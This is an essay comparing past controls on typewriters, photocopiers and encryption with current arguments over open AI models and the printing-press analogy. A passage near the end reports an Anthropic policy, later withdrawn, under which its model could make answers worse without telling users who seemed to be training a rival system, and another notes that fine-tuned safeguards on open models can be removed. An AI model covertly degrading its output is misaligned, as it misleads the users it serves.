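In March 1983 the government of Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's Communist dictator, ordered people to register their typewriters with the police. The decree took effect on 28 April, and its stated purpose was to stop anti-Communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. LeCun has cited the decree in arguing against restrictions on AI.

People needed police permission to keep, buy or inherit a typewriter and could not lend or rent it out, according to a summary published by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. The summary dates the decree to October 1985, but Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* covered the new restrictions in April 1983. Every year, owners had to take their machines to a police station to show that nobody had tampered with the keys, The New York Review of Books reported. Shops did not sell typewriters, and owners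 had to explain why they needed one, according to the Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014).

The yearly inspection mattered because no two typewriters print quite alike. A letter may sit slightly high, lean, or have a nick in the metal. An examiner who has both a leaflet and a sample from the same machine can often match these faults. Police without a register need a suspect before they can compare anything, but a sample from every legal machine lets them, in principle, start from the leaflet and search for a match. Old samples become less useful because type wears and an owner can file down a letter.

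Romanian officials had tried registration before. The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), a report the agency marked as unevaluated, describes an earlier decree with the same aim. Ion Bugan typed leaflets on a machine he kept buried in his yard. The World's *How one writer retraced her roots through Romania's secret police records* (2014) calls unregistered typewriters contraband, but Pan Macmillan's *Burying the Typewriter* dates his protest to 10 March 1983, seven weeks before the new decree took effect, so an older rule may have applied. He protested openly, so the police had little need for type samples to find him.

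There is less evidence about how strictly the police enforced the decree. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), a fiercely partisan émigré magazine, claimed that an 84-year-old widow was jailed for three months over an old machine in her attic. Nothing else seems to confirm this. Voyame (1989) reported to the UN in *Question of the Violation of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* that officials still checked typewriters and photocopiers every year. The Romanian government had refused to cooperate with him, so he relied partly on people who had fled to Hungary.

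### A ten-year hunt for one author

*Atrapar el viento* (Șincan, 2022) uses secret police files to reconstruct one search in much fuller detail. On 12 August 1977 a woman found a leaflet in a Bucharest church. It asked Catholics to pray that Ceaușescu would legalise the Greek Catholic Church, which the government had forced to merge with the Orthodox Church in 1948. Copies turned up across the country, and in November Radio Free Europe, a US-funded station in Munich, broadcast a related appeal.

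Officers compared the leaflets with samples from suspects' typewriters. They seized an Orthodox priest's typewriter and later cleared him. They chemically tested six envelopes and 33 sheets of paper, and had postal workers help draw portraits of the sender. In 1980 they took fingerprints from the cellophane around flowers on a bishop's grave.

The police did not settle on an author until April 1988, when they compared the leaflet with a new political manifesto and concluded that Mihai Pop, an engineer turned priest, had written both. By then the typewriter decree had been in force for five years. The original machine may have been unregistered or long gone, or the police may have been unable to search so many samples. Readers also made tracing harder by copying the leaflet themselves. In a conversation the police recorded, one man told his family he had thought of making a few copies to cheer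 up priests who had suffered. Had he done so, matching the type on one of his copies would have led the police to him rather than to the author.

### Did the decree reduce dissent?

Underground publishing was weaker in Romania than in Poland, Hungary or the Soviet Union. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016) attributes this to Ceaușescu's secret police and mentions typewriter registration as one of their methods. But dissidents had also published little before the 1983 registration decree, and the police had already broken up *Ellenpontok*, a Hungarian-language underground journal, in late 1982.

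Some people avoided typewriters. In early 1983 Radu Filipescu, an engineer in Bucharest, printed thousands of leaflets with home-made equipment and put them in letterboxes until officers caught him that May. In 1988 a few journalists prepared an underground newspaper with type that a printer had smuggled out of work, and the police arrested them in January 1989. Others imported texts. Borbély Ernő, a philosophy teacher who led a tiny group of dissident Hungarians, got his from Hungary, Austria and France. He also hoped that Western radio stations, which Romanians could hear at home, would broadcast his group's writing.

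The decree probably made typed leaflets rarer, because even a small chance that police would match a leaflet to its typewriter was frightening when the penalty was prison. However, informers, hidden microphones and the threat of losing a job also discouraged them, and nobody can separate these effects from the decree's. Soviet police also held typewriter samples, yet Soviet readers typed out far more material.

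### The locked photocopiers of Moscow

Soviet officials saw photocopiers as a danger early on. P4Photel's *Putin can't stop the internet* reposts a story in which the KGB, the Soviet secret police, smashed a copying machine built by a scientist named Fridkin because his visitors might copy something prohibited. Mikoyan (2001) writes in *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* that the authorities set special procedures for such machines in the early 1960s. Mikoyan, the son of a senior Soviet politician, edited a magazine at a Moscow institute. To copy an article, he needed a signature from the institute's director or a deputy, until his superiors let him sign for himself.

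People got around Soviet restrictions on copying. Staff in one institute's printing section took bribes to reproduce philosophy and the songs of Vladimir Vysotsky, and when the director forbade this, the bribes went up. When the KGB sent agents to test printing offices, many of them managed to use the machines without permission. The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits* describes six photocopiers in the back office of a Soviet newspaper, where staff were known to let themselves in after hours.

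But Mikoyan knew of no politically dangerous text copied in his institute's printing section. People were more willing to risk their jobs copying poetry, which carried a mild penalty, than copying a call to change the government. The controls, which lasted until 1989, therefore did much of what the KGB wanted even though employees broke them all the time.

### How typed texts multiplied

Soviet dissidents mostly used typewriters instead. Samizdat, roughly "self-publishing", was the practice of typing out a banned text and passing it on. A typist put several sheets of paper into the machine with carbon paper between them, so each keystroke marked every sheet. John Crowfoot, a translator, told Journalism Is Not a Crime that this gave six copies at once. The scholar Ann Komaromi told Alfaro that typists liked thin onionskin paper because it allowed more carbon copies and was easy to hide.

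Weeks of typing produced only six copies of a novel, so a text's reach depended on readers who typed it again. Suppose a share *p* of the six copies reach someone who retypes the text. Each typing then leads to an average of *R* = 6*p* more. If one copy in three leads to a retyping, *R* is 2 and the number of new copies doubles each round, giving a total of 186 copies after five rounds and 6,138 after ten. If fear cuts the share to one in ten, *R* is 0.6 and the total levels off at about 15 (6 ÷ 0.4). The police can therefore contain a text without finding every typist if they frighten enough readers to keep *R* below 1.

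The figures are invented, but they help explain why the police took small runs seriously. Mikoyan describes an illegal journal that argued for a more humane socialism and had only a few dozen copies. The KGB traced it to the typewriter of his institute director's secretary, whose son-in-law had borrowed the machine. Five or six young people spent a year in jail, and the secretary lost her job.

The *Chronicle of Current Events*, which began in 1968 and reported political trials and abuses, survived much longer. Its editors told readers to give news to the person who had supplied their copy, who would pass it back up the chain, so no reader had to know the editors' names. Arrests stopped it for about a year and a half from late 1972, but it returned, and others kept it going until the early 1980s.

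The samizdat readership inside the country was active but "maybe not particularly large," according to Parisi (2015), in *Samizdat between practices*. A text could reach many more people once a copy was carried abroad. *Samizdat 1968* (Corti, 2018) reports that Russian-language journals in France, West Germany and the United States published samizdat, and that the British lecturer Peter Reddaway translated the first eleven issues of the *Chronicle* into English. Western radio stations then read texts to Soviet listeners. Later research suggests that roughly a quarter of Soviet adults heard a Western station in a typical week around 1980, despite jamming.

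### Why the United States treated encryption as a weapon

American officials had a similar worry about encryption, which could stop them from reading what people wrote. The British had decoded the Zimmermann telegram in the First World War, and codebreaking had helped the Allies win the Second. US law therefore put strong encryption on the same list as tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

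Governments also had a technical lead for a while. Older ciphers required two people to share a secret key before they could write to each other. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, found a method that removed this requirement, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT independently found the same method in 1977 and published it. The British agency didn't reveal that it had been first until 1997.

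The MIT method, called RSA after its inventors, is short enough to show in full. The owner of the key chooses two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 and a second number, 3. Anyone can then encrypt the message 4 by calculating 4³ = 64 and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. To decrypt it, the owner raises 31 to the power of 7 and again takes the remainder, which is 4. The 7 is kept secret. It is easy to calculate from the two primes, but not from their product when the primes have hundreds of digits. Real systems add safeguards, but a competent programmer anywhere could write one from a published description.

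### PGP and the book

In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let anyone with an ordinary computer encrypt email. He rushed the release because a bill in the US Senate urged companies to make sure the government could read encrypted messages. A friend uploaded the program to American computer networks, and people abroad had it within days. Programmers in New Zealand and Europe helped write the next major version, which used a cipher designed in Switzerland.

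In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, because export officials did not control books. In 1994 they ruled that a cryptography textbook could leave the country freely, but that a floppy disk with the book's code needed a licence. In 1997 PGP's developers exported a later version on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and corrected the scanning errors.

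Scanning was tedious, but only one group had to do it, and only once. After the volunteers finished, anyone with a modem could get the program for almost nothing, whereas smuggling a photocopier into Moscow provided only one machine.

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the US government after officials told him that export controls required him to get a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that code was speech and that the government could not demand approval before publication. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 so did two of three appeal judges. The appeal court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the controls before the rehearing. *Bernstein v. United States* put pressure on the government but never produced a final ruling on export controls.

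### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, a chip called Clipper that would encrypt telephone calls strongly but still let the police decrypt them. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Officers with legal authority to tap a call could ask for both halves. During each call, the chip also sent a block of data that identified the chip and contained the key for that call, encrypted so that only the government could read it.

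In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with a test value of only 16 bits. A cheater could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts and, on average, less than an hour. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the police could not decrypt it. Buyers had little reason to want the chip anyway, because it was voluntary, its cipher was secret, and foreign customers did not want American agencies holding their keys. Hardly anyone outside the government bought it, and officials had abandoned it by 1996.

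Even so, governments' fear of encryption was reasonable. In 1995 police in Manila seized a laptop from Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center two years earlier, and found encrypted files about a plot to blow up American airliners. But in 2000, the first year for which US courts had to report encryption found in wiretaps, officers encountered it in 22 wiretaps and could still read the messages in all of them. Investigators complained much more often about messages they couldn't decrypt once phones encrypted them by default, well over a decade later.

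### What the export rules did achieve

The rules did affect ordinary software. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student with access to about 120 workstations found such a key in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. To comply with the rules, Netscape made a web browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everybody else, and many Americans used the weak version because it was easier to get.

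Export controls on strong encryption worked at first because most of the world's browsers and operating systems came from companies under American law. They could not last, because by 1999 researchers had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and American firms complained that they were losing sales. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls, let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength after a single review, except to embargoed countries. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many secure websites into using the weak keys that the rules had required in exported software. In 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

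### Where restriction held

| | Romanian typewriters | Soviet photocopiers | US encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a copy | Hours of typing for a handful | Low, with access to a machine | Almost nothing |
| Rare parts | A machine shops did not sell | An imported machine and its supplies | None beyond an ordinary computer |
| Tracing users | Possible with a type sample | Easy on paper, but staff took bribes | Hard |
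| Jurisdictions | One for machines, several for texts | One for machines, several for texts | Dozens with capable programmers |
| How long it held | Under seven years, until the regime fell | More than 25 years, with leaks | Days for PGP, about eight years for ordinary software |

How well these restrictions worked seems to have depended mostly on whether the technology needed rare parts. The Soviet government could lock photocopiers away because nobody could build one at home, and that control lasted longest. Typewriters were already in private hands when Ceaușescu issued his decree, so the police had to rely on tracing typed documents, which is slower and depends on fear. Encryption users needed only equipment that millions of people already owned.

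Leaks were more serious when copies were easier to make. When each typing produced six copies, an arrest removed a real part of the supply, but arresting Zimmermann would not have removed PGP from a single computer. Foreign jurisdictions limited all three restrictions. Romanians and Russians could get texts from abroad but not the machines to copy them, while encryption users could get the software itself.

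The comparison leaves out how far each government was willing to go. Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States, and Bernstein could sue the government without losing his career. If Congress had made possessing PGP a crime, the program would still have existed, but far fewer people would have dared to use it. The failure of the export rules therefore suggests that encryption methods will cross borders, but it is weaker evidence that a determined government cannot stop its own citizens from using them.

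## How is the printing press used in arguments about AI?

Attempts to restrict copying have had mixed results, but people who cite the printing press in debates about AI usually focus on the failures. Yann LeCun uses them to argue for open models. Other writers have concluded from the history of printing that governments should regulate how people use a technology rather than the technology itself, that countries harm themselves by restricting it, or that power soon becomes concentrated in a new group.

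### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun made the comparison on a podcast in March 2024 and again in June 2026, first in Paris, shortly after the US directive against Anthropic, and then at the United Nations. His argument in the UN speech, which Belshaw transcribed, has four premises:

- People will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, on devices such as smart glasses.
- Every assistant is biased, and a handful of American and Chinese companies make the leading ones.
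- Most countries cannot build a leading model, so they need an open one that they can adapt.
- People who want to limit access exaggerate what criminals and terrorists could do with AI.

He concluded that limiting access for security reasons would be like limiting the use of the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". He said people need many different assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. In a conversation after the speech, he named concentrated technological power as the concrete danger from AI, according to Richardson (2026), in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*.

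LeCun's alternative is Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would train one open model together. Each participant would train on its own books and archives and send the others numerical parameters instead of the texts. Anyone could then adapt the model for a particular language or culture.

The best reply comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor how people use a model or take it back after its developer releases the weights (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). LeCun answers that a recipe for a weapon is not a weapon and that defenders will have AI too. In Seoul in October 2026, he added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에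 반박* (박, 2026). But fine-tuning protects a closed model much better than an open one, because anyone who downloads the open model's weights can undo it with more fine-tuning.

LeCun has also accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Amodei denied this in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026).

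Whether this amounts to a ban depends on the test. No powerful open model would pass if developers had to prove that nobody could remove its safeguards, but many probably would if developers only had to show that the model could not do great harm without them. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Amodei rejected the choice between regulation and wide distribution as a false one, but the first test would force that choice.

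The motives of each side do little to settle the argument. A Financial Times analysis found that about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). This fits LeCun's charge that Amodei exaggerates the danger to stay in control, but it also fits sincere worry. LeCun has a commercial interest too, since he founded an open-source AI company that raised €1 billion. OpenAI sells closed models but signed an industry letter against restricting open ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

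LeCun's own forecasts raise more problems for his argument. According to TechCentral.ie, he said in Paris that the American order would not have a very large effect and that many new Chinese models are open. At the UN he predicted that open AI would inevitably displace closed AI, as free software displaced the proprietary systems that companies like Sun Microsystems sold in the 1990s. If he is right, a restriction by one country mostly hurts that country's companies and customers. For restriction to concentrate power as he fears, many governments would have to adopt and enforce it.

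### Checking LeCun's history

LeCun gave the longest version of his history in Lex Clips' *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (2024) and added the claim about Bible reading in Paris.

| LeCun's claim | The record |
|---|---|
| Without printing, Europe would still be feudal | Serfdom had nearly disappeared from England by 1500, when few people there could read, and it became harsher in parts of eastern Europe after printing arrived. |
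| When printing spread, "everyone could read the Bible" | Perhaps one German in twenty could read in about 1500. |
| Bible reading created Protestantism and 200 years of religious conflict | Cities with early presses were more likely to become Protestant, but Luther also needed a prince's protection, and the largest of the wars ended about 130 years after his protest. |
| The Catholic Church disliked the press but had no choice | Church officials were among Gutenberg's first big customers, and they later tried to control what printers published rather than abolish printing. |
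| The Ottomans banned printing in Arabic for 200 years | Historians have found no such order, although there is some evidence that Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. |
| The ban protected a powerful corporation of calligraphers | Europeans told this story, but no known Ottoman document confirms it. |

LeCun has changed his mind about the Ottomans' motive for restricting the printing press. In 2024 he said he had assumed that the rulers wanted to protect religious dogma, until Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told him about the calligraphers. He used the calligrapher explanation to argue against people who want to regulate AI to protect jobs. Faisal reports that by November 2026 LeCun had returned to the religious explanation and was using it against Amodei.

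The word "medieval" is also misleading, because the strictest controls on printing came after 1500. London would be a better example for LeCun, because restrictions there concentrated the book trade, but he would then have to explain why censorship in Venice did not have the same effect.

### Howard on licensing

Jeremy Howard, a programmer who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, made a more careful argument that restriction concentrates power. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly a licence to develop or release them.

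Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the weights and let people use only a restricted service. Employees of the licensed companies would still have the full model and could retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one. Governments and rich companies could train their own for about $100 million, by Howard's estimate, and criminals could steal one.

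Licensing would thus mainly exclude law-abiding people with little money. Howard argued that if AI never becomes extremely powerful, licensing is unnecessary and existing law can deal with misuse. If it does, he argued, the gap between people with full access and everybody else becomes intolerable, and the licensing board may become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard's main historical example is the Enlightenment, when, he says, Western societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote. On printing, he quotes the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, who wrote that policymakers "were unlikely to do much to regulate and restrict" such inventions. That is roughly true of the first fifty years of European printing but wrong about the next two hundred. It also contradicts LeCun, whose comparison depends on rulers having resisted the press. Howard and LeCun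 reach much the same policy from opposite accounts of the past, so neither seems to rely much on history.

Howard responds to concerns about misuse by arguing that most people are not malicious and would use powerful AI to protect each other. But a catastrophe may require only one success. Suppose 100 people try to cause one with an open model, and each has an independent 1% chance of succeeding. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If wider access raises the number of attackers to 1,000, defenders must cut each attacker's chance to about 0.1% to keep the overall risk the same.

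These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that Howard's argument depends on defenders with full access improving at least as fast as attackers multiply. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where defenders can often repair software within days, but much less plausible for a new pathogen. Howard suggested protecting dangerous equipment such as DNA printers instead of restricting computers. He admitted this would be a big job, but thought it would be smaller and less invasive than policing everyone's hardware.

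Howard's premise that video gamers could pool their graphics processors to train a competing model now looks less realistic. Training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars, according to Konwinski in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, and far fewer companies can pay that. Higher costs strengthen Howard's worry about a few dominant companies, but they also mean that power could concentrate without any licensing.

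### Who may use the best model for research?

In June 2026 Howard proposed a rule for companies that say they want to slow AI self-improvement. The company with the top-ranked model would promise not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", he wrote in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes.

The rule would be better at narrowing the gaps between companies than at stopping progress, because the second-ranked company could use the top model to build a better one and become the leader. It would then have to stop, but the next company could do the same. The rule would also give a leader a reason to keep its best model private and unranked. Howard does not want a slowdown. He complained that Anthropic used its top model for its own research while saying it would "sabotage" others who tried to do the same.

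Under the policy behind this complaint, Anthropic could make some answers worse without telling the user when the user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objected that Anthropic had "assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that it had decided badly.

Konwinski accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he rejects openness "at all costs". But he thinks people who centralise access for safety overlook the danger of letting a few companies decide who may do frontier research. He argues that researchers make a technology safer by finding each other's mistakes, so shutting most of them out makes AI less safe. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for a research commons where independent scientists could use the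 best models and enough computing power to study them.

Konwinski compares AI with railways, telecommunications, oil, electricity and the Internet, and does not mention the printing press. Most of his examples needed enormous investment, so they match the cost of frontier AI better than the press does. He also disagrees with LeCun about inevitability, arguing that the Internet stayed open because particular people, such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, made particular decisions at the right time.

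His proposal does not say who would choose the scientists. A commons that gave everybody access to dangerous capabilities would be open regardless of the harm, while one that screened applicants would still require them to get permission, though from a less self-interested gatekeeper. In aviation and medicine, two of his examples of progress through open criticism, regulators also approve products before the public can use them.

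### Regulating what people do with AI

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks arguments about who should have the technology come too late. In Brookings' *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (2024), he argues that nobody could control the press because other people could copy and improve Gutenberg's design. AI has spread in the same way, he says, with more than 8,000 open-source generative models on one software-sharing site. He therefore thinks governments should deal with AI's effects. Existing laws cover scams, discrimination and identity theft, he says, but he also wants rules for the digital platforms that made AI possible, and new expert agencies that can respond quickly to harms nobody has foreseen.

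Wheeler's precedent is Pope Leo X's 1515 rule that books be approved before printing. He calls the rule "ham-handed" but says it shows how a ruler who cannot control a machine tries to control what it produces.

Leo's rule is a poor precedent for Wheeler's proposal. It required approval before publication, when a book could not yet have harmed anyone, so it resembles a requirement to test AI models before release more than it resembles a law against fraud. It also failed to stop Luther's work from being printed. England after 1695 is a better precedent, because the government prosecuted authors and printers only after publication.

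Rulers did sometimes control the printing press, as the long bans on presses in Brazil and most English towns show. Restrictions on copying have worked best where people needed rare equipment, and frontier AI models need a great deal of it. Most of the 8,000 models that Wheeler counts were presumably small or variations on other models, so the number shows that AI in general is hard to control, but not that the most powerful systems are.

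Wheeler's approach works well for harms that courts can punish and victims can recover from. A bank can refund a stolen deposit, and the same law can apply whether the thief used an open model, a closed one or a telephone. The approach works badly for irreversible harms, which are what supporters of testing before release worry about most.

### Did countries lose by restricting printing?

A version of the argument against restriction is older than the present AI industry. Dewar (1998) compared printing with the Internet in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. He argued that the press was the first technology that let one person reach many people quickly, and that networked computers were the first that let many people reach many others. Both changed how people stored, found, owned and learned information.

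The most important effects of printing were unintended. Erasmus wanted a more accurate Bible, but his work helped prepare the way for the Reformation. Copernicus set out to correct an old astronomical text and ended up proposing that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe. Governments could not have judged the press by its early uses. Dewar expected the Internet's main effects to take decades to appear.

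In his view, the countries that "regulated the printing press least gained the most", and those that suppressed it fell behind and were still suffering for it. He concluded that governments should regulate the Internet as little as possible and try many small experiments.

Dewar called his paper "speculation of the highest order", and its evidence on regulation is thin. He attributes China's different path to its thousands of characters and watery ink, and Korea's to scholars who preferred Chinese characters to their own alphabet. Neither explanation involves regulation, and Chinese publishers did have a huge trade in woodblock books. His Islamic example relies largely on a suppression of printing that historians have had trouble documenting.

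His European evidence is better. Dutch printers published scientific books that Catholic censors had banned, and research on the Church's lists of banned books suggests that censorship reduced both printing and scholarship. But England does not fit his argument. Its government limited the number of master printers for most of the seventeenth century, yet Newton's *Principia* appeared there in 1687 with an official licence, and England later became the first industrial country. Lightly regulated places such as the Dutch Republic were also rich, urban and politically divided, so it is hard to tell how much they owed to their freedom to print.

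### Power that disperses and gathers again

American governments mostly left Internet companies alone for the next two decades, but a few very large firms still came to dominate search, social media and online shopping. This suggests that restriction is not the only thing that concentrates power.

Posada, Weller and Wong (2021) argue in *We Haven't Gone Paperless Yet* that a major new information technology first takes power away from the people who held it, and that power then concentrates again among new actors who are better at using the technology. In their account, printing broke the Church's control over the written word and strengthened printers, publishers and states. They see the same two phases in datafication, the conversion of human life into digital records that companies can analyse.

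Universities and public agencies built the early Internet, and many people expected it to weaken elites. Private companies took it over in the 1980s and 1990s. The companies that survived the crash in Internet shares around 2000 bought the patents of those that failed and later bought competitors, while regulators did little to stop them. Each search or post gave these companies more data, which helped them improve their services and attract more users.

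Facial recognition shows both phases in a single industry. The Internet let millions of people publish photographs of themselves and their friends. Clearview AI then collected, by its own account, 3 billion pictures of faces from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, and more than 2,400 law enforcement agencies used its services. Much of the power to use what people had published went to one company and the police.

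The printing half of the comparison is weaker. Printing across Europe never became concentrated in a few firms the way Internet services did. London's closed trade depended on royal charters and decrees, and most printers elsewhere gained little political power. Posada and colleagues cite Russian printing workers who helped undermine censorship in 1905, but this was four and a half centuries after Gutenberg, and a theory that allows such a long delay is very hard to disprove.

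Printing also lacked the clearest cause of concentration in their account. A Venetian printer got no record of which pages his customers read, so selling more books did not automatically teach him how to make better ones. Their explanation for the rise of the large Internet companies may well be right, but it depends more on data than on any resemblance to the press. It is still a warning for LeCun, because publishing a model's weights would not stop power from gathering around whoever had the most users, data or computing power.

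### Is AI a way of passing on knowledge?

In February 2026, LeCun described language models as systems for retrieving information and compared them to an evolution of the printing press, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). The comparison works best if AI, like a press, distributes what people already know.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models belong with writing, print and Internet search, not with intelligent agents. Humans make progress largely by learning from each other, they write, and each of those earlier technologies made this easier. Large models summarise and reorganise what people have written. They also resemble markets and bureaucracies, which reduce information about millions of people to prices or categories. On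 this view, people should worry less about a machine with its own goals and more about who gains when a summary replaces the original, for example the companies that distribute information or the people who create it.

The obvious objection is that companies now use AI models as agents that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, whereas a printing press never chose a text or set its own type. LeCun himself makes an exception for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and models "can invent new things a little bit". By the end of 2026, AI had proved major open conjectures in mathematics, so "a little bit" was a considerable understatement. Printing is useful evidence about AI as a way of passing on knowledge, but a poor guide to AI as a kind of worker.

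### Is the comparison too loose?

In *AI is (not) the new*, Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) think that most comparisons between AI and technologies like the printing press are too vague to guide policy. People who call AI a new printing press may mean that it spreads information widely, weakens established authorities or changes culture quickly, and each meaning suggests a different response. The researchers propose that anyone making a comparison should specify the human activity that the technology affects, the principle on which it organises that activity, and the mechanism that puts the principle into practice.

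A library catalogue points readers to sources, where they can see who wrote the text and judge whether to trust it. A language model instead calculates a probable answer from patterns across its training data, so the reader may not see where the answer came from. Developers can make a model consult documents and cite them, but it still blends what it finds into new text.

They distinguish structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on human choices and institutions. Their example of a structural consequence of printing is the ability to produce thousands of identical copies. The division of the Catholic Church was contingent because it also required translators and princes who protected the reformers.

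This distinction helps test LeCun's claim that open models would give people a wide variety of assistants. Cheap copying of published weights is structural, since nothing in the technology prevents it. Variety is contingent because somebody has to pay to adapt a model for Estonian or Swahili speakers, and those speakers have to prefer it to an American or Chinese product. LeCun told the UN that "people will just use the best system that's around". If so, one excellent open model could leave users with little more variety than one excellent closed model, unless many groups adapted it well. Permitting open models would therefore not guarantee variety, although banning them would make it much harder to achieve.

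Qadri and colleagues admit that the line between the two kinds of consequence is not always clear. They ask whether AI's opacity is unavoidable or results from developers' decisions not to publish training data or invest in understanding their models. Even their printing example, that the press permanently eliminated the errors of hand-copying, is doubtful for the reasons Johns gave in reply to Eisenstein. Printers introduced errors of their own and could repeat them a thousand times. A Bible printed in London in 1631, for example, omitted the "not" from the commandment against adultery.

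A loose comparison can be enough to refute a sweeping claim. Brazil's long ban on presses disproves the claim that governments can never stop an information technology, however little a press resembles an AI model. But the ban cannot show whether a particular restriction on AI would work. That requires the details that Qadri and colleagues ask for.

### Which step each argument needs

Writers who use or criticise the comparison with printing rely on different steps of the early-control argument: that few people control the technology at first (1), that they gain power from it (2), that the gain lasts (3), and that wide use would remove it (4).

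| Author | Steps the argument needs |
|---|---|
| LeCun | 1, 2 and 4, with 3 only where the law keeps out competitors |
| Howard | All four, and 3 in its strongest form, because better AI helps its owner build better AI |
| Konwinski | 1, 2 and 3, and a limited version of 4 in which wider access for researchers is enough |
| Wheeler | None, and he rejects 1 because he thinks AI has already spread too far to control |
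| Dewar | 2 and 3, applied to countries that used printing freely and kept their lead over those that did not |
| Posada and colleagues | 2, but they reject 4 because new holders gather power after a technology spreads |
| Farrell and co-authors | None, although 2 is the question they most want people to study |
| Qadri and colleagues | None, since they ask whether each step follows from the technology or from human choices |

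LeCun and Howard want similar policies, but evidence about step 3 would affect their arguments differently. LeCun expects open models to overtake closed ones unless governments interfere, so his argument depends on a leader's advantage being temporary. Howard fears that companies with full access will move further ahead of everyone else. If competitors keep matching the best models quickly, LeCun's forecast becomes more believable and Howard's concern less urgent. If the leaders pull away even without laws that favor them, Howard was right to worry about the gap, but licensing was not its main cause.

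## Who gets the strongest AI first, and how fast does it spread?

By early December 2026, anyone with enough hardware could download an AI model that scored about as well as the best one on sale three months earlier. But only a few companies could train a frontier model, and outsiders could only guess how good those companies' unreleased models were. How fast AI spreads depends on which of four things people mean by "spreads".

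| What spreads | Who has it in late 2026 | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a service | Hundreds of millions of people | Yes, within hours |
| Ownership of weights | Anyone who downloads them, for models some months behind the best | Not once people have copies |
| The ability to train a rival | A few companies at the frontier, more of them just behind it | Partly, by restricting chips |
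| Access to unreleased models | The developer's staff, chosen partners and government testers | Yes, at any time |

### Using a service

AI offered as a service can spread faster than any earlier information technology. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and three days later described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That figure probably counts everyone with access, including people who never used the model. Even so, it spread much faster than printing, which took fifty years to reach one in nine historic European cities.

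Customers get different amounts of use because running a large model takes scarce computing power. Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from its subscriptions in July and charge for it separately. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks competition, mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made this plan untenable. From 20 July, the most expensive plans included the model for up to half of a customer's usage limit, while people on cheaper plans got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay extra.

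Prices are falling too. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring public model in December, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its weaker predecessor, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50.

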